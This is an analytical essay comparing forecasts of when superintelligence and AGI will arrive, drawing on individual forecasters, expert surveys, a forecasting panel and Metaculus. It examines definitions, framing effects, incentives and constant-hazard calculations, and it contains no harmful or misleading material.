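| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | ASI, AI Futures Project | More than 10% | Shown only as a curve | 2027–2195 (secondhand) | Unclear |
| Lifland | January 2026 | ASI, AI Futures Project | More than 10% | Shown only as a curve | 2028–2165 (secondhand) | Unclear |
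| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 33% by November 2027 | Not given | Not given | No slowdown |
| Patel | 2026 | Superintelligence | Expects it by then | Not given | Not given | Not stated |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early superintelligence | No probability | "A couple of years" away | Not given | Current trajectory |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and three others | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Not given | Not given | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
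| The same six | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | More than 50% | 2027 | Not given | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | TED-AI | More than 50% | About mid-2029 | 2027 to after 2050 (early 2026) | Unclear |
| Lifland | April 2026 | TED-AI | Less than 50% | About mid-2033 | Not given | Unclear |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Before 2030 | Not given; 80% by January 2035 | As fast as technically feasible |
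| Greenblatt (probably) | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by about late 2028 | About 2031 | Not given | Not stated |
| Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Between 25% and 50% | 2034 | Not given; middle half 2027–2045 | Not stated |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | About 20% by early 2031 | 2038 | About 2029–2126 | Not stated |
| Erdil | 2026 | Full automation | 20% before 2029 for AI beyond any human expert | 2040 | Not given | Not stated |
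| Cotra | 2023 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs | Not given | About 2036 | Not given | Not stated |
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | About even odds within one to three years | 2027–2029 | Not given; 90% by 2036 | Not stated |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% | About 2030 | Not given | Not stated |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | No probability | "A decade" away | Not given | Not stated |
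| LeCun | March 2024 | Human-level AI | No probability | At least a decade away | Not given | Not stated |

The April medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland are calculated from their January 2026 medians for TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) put at December 2030 and January 2035. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved both about a year and a half earlier. The conditions on both forecasts are "unclear" because the project did not settle until August whether its forecasts allowed for a slowdown.

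### Superintelligence itself

The AI Futures Project publishes its ASI forecasts as curves, without stating the medians in the text. The two intervals in the table come from a forum commenter's reading of the January 2026 figures. The commenter may have been reading either the two men's own forecasts or their model's output, so these numbers are less reliable than the others.

If the commenter's figures are roughly right, the forecasts have long tails. At a constant hazard, the date with a 90 percent chance is about 22 times as far away as the date with a 10 percent chance. If Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was the middle of 2027, a year and a half ahead, a constant hazard would put his 90th percentile at about 2059, but the commenter gives 2195. For Lifland, the same calculation gives about 2080, compared with 2165. Both men must have expected the hazard to fall a long way if ASI didn't arrive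 fairly soon. The figures also mean that Kokotajlo, whom some people know only for predicting superintelligence in 2027, gave a 10 percent chance to its arriving after 2195 or never.

Newspapers have misreported Kokotajlo's views in particular. The AI Futures Project complained in January that The Guardian, The Independent and others had compared its old modal year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, so his forecast had moved back by about two and a half years, not the roughly four that the articles implied. Several articles also reported the default date on the project's website as his opinion, but that date came from running the model with Lifland's parameters. The project has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

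Christiano gives the boldest probability for superintelligence in the table. His one-in-three chance by November 2027 implies at least a one-in-three chance by the end of 2030. But the figure is conditional on nobody slowing down, reached the public through Patel's summary, and rests on a standard of power that a fairly narrow system might meet.

Patel has changed his mind a lot. In 2025 he gave a median of 2032 for AI that could learn on the job as easily as a human, for any white-collar work. He also said that a broad curve by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, pretty much captured his uncertainty. He now expects superintelligence by 2030. Unless he thinks a superintelligence could lack the ability to learn on the job, he now expects a harder milestone sooner than he used to expect the easier one.

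Altman has talked about superintelligence for longer than most company heads, but his forecasts are vague. In September 2024 he wrote that it might be "a few thousand days" away, and might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. In February 2026 he told a summit in Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years off. That statement is hard to score because a person could sincerely make it whether they thought the probability was 25 percent or 60 percent.

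### Milestones on the way

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalls why his colleague Kokotajlo had short timelines when they began the scenario in early 2024. AI already seemed to Kokotajlo very good at everything except long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress through a task with very many steps. If that was the main gap, and companies could train for it, a few years might be enough.

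By August 2026, Kokotajlo had guessed how fast AI was speeding up programmers, how fast AI companies' revenue was growing and how long a task AI could complete. All three guesses gave much the same date for the automated coder. He also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that reality was moving at about 75 percent of the scenario's speed, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. At 60 percent, it would arrive in early 2028. He moved the model's date just one month earlier and became slightly more confident in it.

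I would not treat these four forecasts as independent, because the three extrapolations use the same model of growth in computing power and software, and Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three. An editor of the forecast would therefore have good reason to discount the four.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they picked parameters, though they tried not to look at the results first. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than if three people with no connection to each other had produced it.

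In the same update, Lifland kept his automated-coder date later than the model's, for the reasons he had given in December. An earlier forecast also supported him. For *AI 2027*, the team's model had put the superhuman coder in December 2028 while he said 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. After the automated coder, he expected faster progress than the model predicts, mainly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In January, his date for TED-AI was therefore earlier than the model's, despite his later date for the automated coder.

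Halstead published his own forecast for the first time in August. The model gave him a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, and he cut these to 60 and 80 percent because they felt too confident. Some of his reasons favored raising them instead. He expected more spending on AI than the model's inputs reflected, and he took AI's progress in research taste as a sign that human-level coding was nearer. The deciding factor seems to have been his allowance for unknown problems, which he thought should push the median later. That makes sense for a date only a few years off, since a surprise can bring it forward by two or three years at most but can delay it by decades.

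All of these individual forecasts predate METR's November report on Anthropic's pace. The joint November figures are newer, but they belong to the group.

Greenblatt probably wrote both a 2025 forum post forecasting the full automation of AI research and a reply to Ord's essay saying that most people should focus on short timelines, though neither attribution is certain. The post gave a median of January 2034 and a 25th percentile of July 2030, both about two years later than its writer had thought at the start of 2025. If Greenblatt wrote both, his median had moved earlier again, to about 2031, by the time he replied to Ord. The post suggests that the 25th percentile may matter more than the median, presumably because people have to be ready by the early date. It also gives a median of January 2032 for a lower milestone, at which AI speeds up AI research as much as if a company's staff worked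 ten times faster.

According to the comment, these numbers are close to a view formed without deferring to others. Deferring fully would widen the distribution a bit, make the median later and raise the chance of very early arrival. This disclosure is unusually helpful because few of the other people in the table say how much their numbers depend on other people's views.

A Redwood Research post responding to Anthropic, probably also by Greenblatt, gave a chance of around 6 percent that "powerful AI", as the post defines it, would arrive by early 2027. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, has given no date that belongs in the table, but he puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He must therefore think it at least that likely that AI capable of a takeover will arrive in that time.

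Alexander starts from the same observation as Kokotajlo. On Astral Codex Ten he argues that AI is already clever enough in some sense for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but is held back by confusion, poor awareness of its situation and a weak ability to act on its own. Based on measured time horizons, he thinks AI could overcome these limits around the early end of his range. His later dates allow for an unforeseen obstacle. Progress might be harder at the top of the human range, where there is less training data, AI might never learn to remember properly, or a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow research more than he expects. He puts a 25% probability on dates after 2045, partly because he has a general suspicion that he is wrong about everything.

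He says he prefers Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's because he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation and can't quite follow Kokotajlo's argument that limited computing power won't slow the discovery of better algorithms. In his representative scenario, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense arrives in the late 2030s, but he gives no probability for superintelligence by a particular date.

Ord defines his milestone as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. One reader objected that people will never agree on when an AI "could" take over, so the forecast will be as hard to judge as any forecast of AGI. Ord granted that the definition is vague but saw no sharper one that would serve his purpose, which is to know the deadline for work on AI risk. A measurable test such as "99 percent of remote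 jobs" would leave forecasters arguing about the last 1 percent, some of which people may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. Ord seems right that a sharper definition wouldn't be more useful for planning, though the reader also seems right that the forecast will be hard to judge.

His interval is so wide because well-informed people with different kinds of expertise disagree by decades, and he thinks anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume that few of those who disagree see the question more clearly. His median of 2038 is therefore more the middle of a very wide spread than a finding about AI, and an argument about algorithms or chips would probably change it less than it would change Lifland's.

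Cotra's figure is the oldest of the numerical forecasts. In a written discussion in 2023, she, Kokotajlo and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Her median was about 13 years away, between Kokotajlo's four and Erdil's forty. AI has progressed very fast in the three years since then, so the 2036 in the table was her estimate before most of the current evidence existed, and it would be unfair to quote it as her present view.

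Erdil's timelines have shortened considerably since that discussion. By 2025 his median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, and in the 2026 conversation his median for full automation was 2040. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* may explain why he still differs from Lifland. It observes that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. It names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company Erdil co-founded. If Erdil shares this view, another year of record benchmark scores would do little to shorten his timelines, and evidence from actual workplaces would do much more.

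### Company heads and sceptics

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he said that the country of geniuses would almost certainly come no later than 2030. "Most likely" could mean either that these were the most probable years or that their probability was above one half, and *AI 2027* has the same ambiguity. If "almost certainly" means 90 percent or more, Amodei put nearly all his probability on a span of about six years, while Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval for TED-AI ran past 2050.

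He sounded less certain in a February 2026 interview with Patel, where he gave the country of geniuses about a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years and roughly even odds of arriving in one to three. His median is therefore fairly short, but the tail of his forecast is of a more usual length.

Hassabis is more cautious. He has repeatedly put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50 percent, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, including scientific invention. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is not in the table. A forum commenter reports that he said superintelligent machines would be available in late 2026, but this may well be a loose paraphrase of Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI, and it would be rash to treat it as his own forecast.

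The sceptics mostly argue about methods and leave the dates vague. Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents still lacked too much, including the ability to go on learning after training. A decade from then is 2035, only a year after Alexander's median, so whether Karpathy counts as a sceptic depends on whom he is compared with. LeCun said in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. He believes language models can't get there, because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models reason too unreliably to become AGI unless they are combined with other methods. None of the three attaches a probability distribution to his position, so it isn't possible to say how surprised Marcus or LeCun would be by superintelligence in 2030.

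### Who gains from which date

Company heads have the most obvious interest. An early date for powerful AI helps Anthropic and OpenAI raise money and recruit. It also invites regulation, so the incentives are mixed, and by November 2026 both companies were asking for limits that would burden them. Their staff also see unreleased systems before anyone else. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives a little weight to company researchers who say that automated AI research is coming soon, and its argument is good. If nobody at these companies thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would be a strong reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do should count slightly in its favour. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything at all, but wishes that it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps that outsiders could check.

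The AI Futures Project has no AI product to sell and describes itself as a small research group funded by donations and grants. It does campaign, however. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on its proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, which short timelines make more urgent. The group's reputation is also tied to a scenario with a year in its title. But Kokotajlo risked millions of dollars of equity, according to 80,000 Hours, by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024. That is good evidence that he means what he says, though it has no bearing on whether he is right.

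Friendship and shared work are probably a bigger problem here than money. The AI Futures Project lists Greenblatt as a co-author of the 2040 proposal, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead. Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more readable, but he said at the time, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that his own median was later than Kokotajlo's, and he suggested reading the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile fast one. Even so, about half the forecasters in the table who publish real probabilities talk to each other regularly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a simple count would suggest.

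Forecasters with later dates have interests too. Mechanize builds training environments for AI agents, a business that does well if AI keeps improving but still has a lot to learn. LeCun has started a company to develop an alternative to language models, and Marcus is known to the public mainly as a critic of them. Ord's interest is milder. He has spent his career on books and new organisations, and although he once believed there was no time left to write another book, he now thinks there probably is. None of this makes any of them wrong. Because some incentives favour earlier dates and others favour later ones, a reader can't correct for them by moving everyone's date later.

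### Who would call 25 percent high

For some of these people, we can set an upper limit on their chance of ASI by 2030 without guessing how long AI would take to get from one milestone to the next. A forecaster can't consistently give ASI a higher chance by 2030 than something ASI would have to include.

Ord would call a 25 percent chance of ASI by the end of 2030 high, though not wildly so, because he gives transformative AI only about a 20 percent chance by early 2031, and ASI would almost certainly qualify as transformative. Karpathy and LeCun would presumably also call it high. Patel and Christiano would call it low, with the usual reservation about Christiano's definition.

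Kokotajlo would almost certainly call 25 percent too low as well. Even the bottom of the November range is 35 percent for TED-AI before 2028, which leaves three more years for the last step. Lifland would probably now call it low too. In April, when his median for TED-AI was still about mid-2033, he might have found 25 percent reasonable or a little high.

The published numbers don't show whether several others could accept 25 percent for ASI. Alexander and the forecaster who is probably Greenblatt each give their milestones a 25 to 50 percent chance by 2030. Both milestones are well short of ASI, so 25 percent is either near the top of what they could accept or above it. Hassabis's 50 percent for AGI leaves more room. Erdil's 20 percent for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 isn't far from the running example, which is surprising because people usually cite him as the leading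 defender of long timelines.

The 80 percent intervals overlap almost completely. On the secondhand figures, Lifland's interval for ASI lies entirely inside Kokotajlo's. Ord's interval for transformative AI and Kokotajlo's for TED-AI both include every year from 2029 to at least 2050. But intervals this wide would overlap even if the forecasters disagreed badly about the next few years, so it helps to compare how much probability each person puts in each period. Ord's essay describes Kokotajlo's curve for TED-AI as of early 2026 in enough detail to do this. The entries are approximate, and the milestones differ.

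| Period | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Ord, transformative AI | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 28% | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 and 2030 | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 to 2038 | 28% | 30% | 28% |
| Later, or never | 22% | 50% | 22% |

The two curves share about 70 percent of their probability. Ord imagines an official who, after hearing Kokotajlo's forecast explained, concludes that the predicted event could be anywhere from next year to six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance of falling outside even that range. Ord thinks this would summarize the forecast better than "four years", and would also be an adequate summary of his own.

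Kokotajlo gave his milestone a 50 percent chance by 2030, and Ord gave his a 20 percent chance. That 30-point difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do before then, and the November update has probably widened it. The two men agree much more closely about the 2030s.

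## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say

A survey can collect forecasts from thousands of researchers, most of whom would never publish one. But surveys usually ask about AI that could replace human workers, and few ask when superintelligence will arrive. Their dates therefore need adjusting before they can be compared with a forecast such as a 25 percent chance of superintelligence by 2030.

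### Published AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The much-quoted median forecasts from that round were that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

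The question about tasks was when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). It assumed that science continues without disruption. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a combined forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

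The 69-year gap between the medians is very odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Different participants answered the two questions (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the split), so nobody contradicted themselves. But chance differences between two large groups of researchers can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Perhaps people think of benchmarks when asked about "every task" and of a nurse or a plumber when asked about "every occupation".

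AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. The gap between the two dates had shrunk to 56 years but was still puzzling. The HLMI date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, and most of the change since then came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

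For the 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six academic venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. There may also be a bias in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

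The researchers' 2023 forecast for HLMI fits a constant hazard of about 3 percent a year almost exactly, which gives roughly a 19 percent chance by the end of 2030. The same calculation gives about 5 percent for all occupations. The 2042 median from the later round, used alone under the same constant-hazard assumption, gives about 21 percent for HLMI.

None of these is a probability of ASI. HLMI covers physical tasks, so a superintelligence without good robots would not qualify. But HLMI only has to beat human workers, which it could do while falling well short of the AI Futures Project's standard for ASI. A forecaster could therefore give ASI a higher or lower probability than HLMI without contradiction.

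### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies how it asks the question. It gives some respondents fixed probabilities, such as 50 percent, and asks for the year by which they think HLMI is that likely. It gives others fixed years and asks for the probabilities. People who supply probabilities tend to give answers that imply later dates, though both methods would recover the same probability curve if people had a complete one in their heads.

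Suppose a researcher is asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent and answers 2045. Asked instead for the chance by a fixed year, 2045, the same researcher might say 30 percent. These answers are inconsistent, though each can seem reasonable on its own, since 2045 sounds far away and 30 percent sounds cautious about something that has never happened. "A 25 percent chance by 2030" answers the fixed-year question, so someone who gives it might, if asked for a median, name an earlier year than their 25 percent would suggest.

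The published dates also depend on how the analyst combines the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the AI Impacts data, in which each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves, and both steps take judgement. The year 2047 therefore depends on the analysts' choices as well as the respondents' answers, and it may not match any one respondent's answer.

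Framing can matter much more than this. In an earlier survey on the risk of human extinction, changing the format of the question changed the typical answer by a factor of about 750,000. People gave far smaller probabilities when asked for odds of "one in so many" than when asked for percentages. Timelines are probably less sensitive to framing, as most people have some feel for what a decade is, but the wording of a question about an unfamiliar event clearly affects the answers.

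### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit good forecasts, has questioned the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds. The panel then had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also questioned 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

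The panel's best-known AGI forecast comes from the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it would.

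The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI by that test before 2100. Given that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047 under the same condition.

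Headlines tend to omit the condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, which puts the overall median at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians isn't generally the median of the products. If the hazard is constant until 2039, the chance by the end of 2030 is only about 7 percent.

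The milestone's definition is slightly uncertain. A footnote in the same article describes it as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is much closer to TED-AI than to the definition in the main text, and a panelist who used the footnote's definition should have given a later date.

The institute did not ask for a date for ASI, but another question from the same round gives a hint. Panelists rated the impact AI will have had by 2040 on a scale whose top level, "technology of the epoch", is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts put 11 percent on that level and 24 percent on the one below, which includes agriculture. If ASI arrived by 2030, it would have ten years to affect the world, so an expert who thought that 25 percent likely would presumably put at least 25 percent on the top two levels combined,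 and perhaps on the top one alone. The average expert's 35 percent for the two levels is consistent with a 25 percent chance of ASI by 2030, but the 11 percent for the top level is consistent with it only if experts imagine a superintelligence that changes the world less than humans did.

An older forecast, from the institute's 2022 tournament, relied on a single judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, instead of a vote. The 169 forecasters estimated the chance that he would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Hadshar and the institute reported estimates of 1 percent from superforecasters, 3 percent from experts as a whole and 9 percent from AI specialists. These figures predate ChatGPT's success and are useful mainly as history.

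### What the 23 percent measures

In 2025 the panel also considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent.

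A critic pointed out that the experts had not said this. Panelists had to choose the best match from only three scenarios, even if reality was likely to fall between two of them or below all three. A world could be closest to the rapid scenario without containing any AI-written masterpieces. The critic also thought that the slow scenario already described something close to AGI, and that it might have made the other two seem less extreme.

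Another problem was that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. The answers are forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities. Someone who forecasts that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win.

The institute accepted both points and changed the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. An institute employee had earlier urged the critic to take the 23 percent seriously as a probability. He admitted that he had misread the question, even though he had answered it himself.

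A defender of the survey, who disclosed that he had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the scenarios had probably not distorted the answers much. He said that if panelists had found the slow scenario absurdly ambitious, they would have given it more than 28 percent. The critic replied that this defence would work whatever the numbers were, since a very high figure for the slow scenario could equally be taken as proof that panelists had not been misled by the framing. The critic seems right. Giving another sample a fourth option would test whether the scenarios distorted the answers.

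The 23 percent is still informative about ASI, even as a vote share. If the average panelist expects "rapid" to get 23 percent of the votes, the chance that it gets a majority could be anything from zero to 46 percent. It can't be higher because a 46 percent chance of getting half the votes already produces an expected share of 23 percent.

The limit on ASI is tighter. If superintelligence had openly arrived by the end of 2030, almost every panelist would surely choose "rapid". An expert who gave that a 40 percent chance would have to expect "rapid" to get at least about 40 percent of the votes, even if it got none in the other futures. So in mid-2025 the average expert could not consistently have given ASI much more than a 23 percent chance by 2030, and probably gave it much less, because some of the expected votes must come from futures with impressive AI but no ASI. The argument fails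 only if an ASI might exist inside a company without the panel knowing.

### People who work closest to the problem

AI safety leaders expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the study of existential risk, surveyed the attendees, 59 of whom agreed to publish their answers. In the survey, AGI meant AI that could do more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it.

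The median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2033, and half of the answers lay between 2031 and 2036. Among the 48 who also answered an optional question, the median date for a 25 percent chance was 2030. The running example of 25 percent by 2030 therefore matches the middle of this group quite well, but for AGI rather than ASI. Several respondents said that robots made their dates later, and one would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer work alone. Such a person might expect a purely intellectual ASI before AGI as the survey defines it, but 25 percent for ASI by 2030 would probably be a little high for most respondents.

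The sample is heavily selected. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, and those who worry mainly about present-day harms rarely attend events about existential risk. One critic added that the organisers chose guests partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, but conceded that this was fair for an event with that focus. The narrow range of answers also shows only how much the respondents' medians differ, not how sure any one respondent is.

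*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics, mostly doctoral students. Ten were recruited through recommendations or professional connections, and the other 15 through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI, so hardly any of them could have been new to the idea.

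Participants broadly agreed that AI would go from helping with code to doing research by itself. They disagreed about what would happen next, and academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviews covered intelligence explosions but did not produce a distribution of dates for ASI, so they can't support or contradict a figure of 25 percent. But the disagreement suggests asking anyone who gives such a figure what they expect to happen after AI can do AI research.

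Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If they are right, the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone could be met well after the capability exists, because its definition requires a commercial product and a panel's recognition of the capability.

### Questions that name superintelligence

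The news outlet Cybernews asked about ASI in a small survey of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The researchers had contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review. The survey defined ASI as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 5.9 percent thought ASI already existed, 20.6 percent expected it in six to ten years and 12.7 percent thought it might take more than 25 years.

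Those groups make up only 39 percent of the sample, and the article does not report how many people expected ASI within five years, which is the figure needed for 2030. Even the full results would not give a probability. If a quarter of respondents expect ASI by 2030, they might all be certain of it or think it barely more likely than not, and the other three quarters might each still give it a substantial chance. The sample is also hard to interpret because one person in seventeen believes superintelligence already exists.

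Müller and Bostrom (2025) also asked about superintelligence in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, but they ran the survey more than a decade before that version appeared online. The experts typically saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. Asking about the two stages separately is sensible, but the answers predate large language models.

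Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, splits the question in a similar way. Its "weakly general AI" must pass a short list of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. Its "general AI" must pass harder ones, including assembling a model car. In February 2026 the median dates were February 2028 and July 2033, according to the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). By 26 July, Metaculus's own list showed that the first date had moved six months later, to August 2028, and the second nine months earlier, to October 2032. Each July median was based on more than 1,700 forecasters.

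Another Metaculus question asks for the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligence. It is the most relevant of the three to the running example, but adding its median to the median date for weak AGI would probably give too early a median for ASI, because both distributions have long tails. Probabilities are easier to combine. If weak AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by August 2028, and ASI then has a 50 percent chance of following by the end of 2030, that route alone gives a 25 percent chance of ASI by the end of 2030. Someone who quotes the running example and accepts Metaculus's date for weak AGI is therefore expecting a gap of little more than two years.

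The start of that gap depends on whether a system passes every item on a rather arbitrary list. When a reader asked Shlegeris for his own median, he declined to work through the definitions because he feared the answer would depend on their details. He said the AI Futures Project's model was close to his views on the gap.

### Why the medians lie decades apart

The table lists the main results, none of which is about ASI. Where a survey gave no figure for 2030, the last column shows an estimate that assumes a constant hazard rate.

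| Who answered | When | Milestone | Median | Chance by the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 | About 19% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | About 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 | About 21% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | 5–6% |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Non-physical occupations | About 2057 (2050 if before 2100) | About 7% |
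| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 90% of roles | 2033 | About 25% |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "General AI" | October 2032 | Less than 50% |

Two readers of the summit survey disagreed about why its dates were so much earlier than those of AI Impacts. One thought the definition explained the gap, because "90 percent of roles" is a more practical test than "all". The other thought the surveys had reached different people. The expert panel's forecast supports the second explanation. The panel's definition of AGI requires no physical skills, lets AI fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost five times as much as human labour. AGI defined this way should come sooner than HLMI, yet the panel gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents had given more than a year before.

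Putting the same question to two groups tests selection more cleanly. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that 91 percent of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. Part of this second gap must come from differences between their jobs, since a programmer's work is easier to automate than a roofer's.

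The expert panel seems to contradict this. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. But only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one of five leading AI companies. A comparison of whole professions could easily miss the divide that Field and colleagues found between those companies and academia. People's views may depend more on where they work and whom they talk to than on what they trained in.

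Timelines probably also depend on how people picture advanced AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists and other experts forecast the American economy for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even if AI surpassed humans on many cognitive and physical tasks, they expected annual growth of only about 4 percent. Someone who thinks such AI would barely double the usual growth rate is unlikely to think it would lead straight to superintelligence.

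Medians also exaggerate the disagreement. If the hazard, or chance per year, is constant, cutting it to a quarter makes the median about four times as far away. The 2023 answers on tasks and occupations imply hazards of about 3 percent and 0.75 percent a year. Their medians are therefore 69 years apart, but their probabilities for 2030 differ by only about 14 percentage points. For somebody deciding what to do before 2030, a group's probability for that year is much more useful than whether its median is 2050 or 2100.

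## Why forecasters with the same evidence give different dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project rebuilt its timelines model, and on the closest comparison its median date for a superhuman coder moved five years later. The project attributed only a little over half a year of that to new measurements of AI. About two years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding completely. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, and counting the computing power that experiments use, which the old model had ignored, added another. Smaller changes to other inputs made up the rest. Since changed assumptions moved one team's date by more than four years, it isn't surprising that separate teams looking at the same benchmarks differ by a decade.

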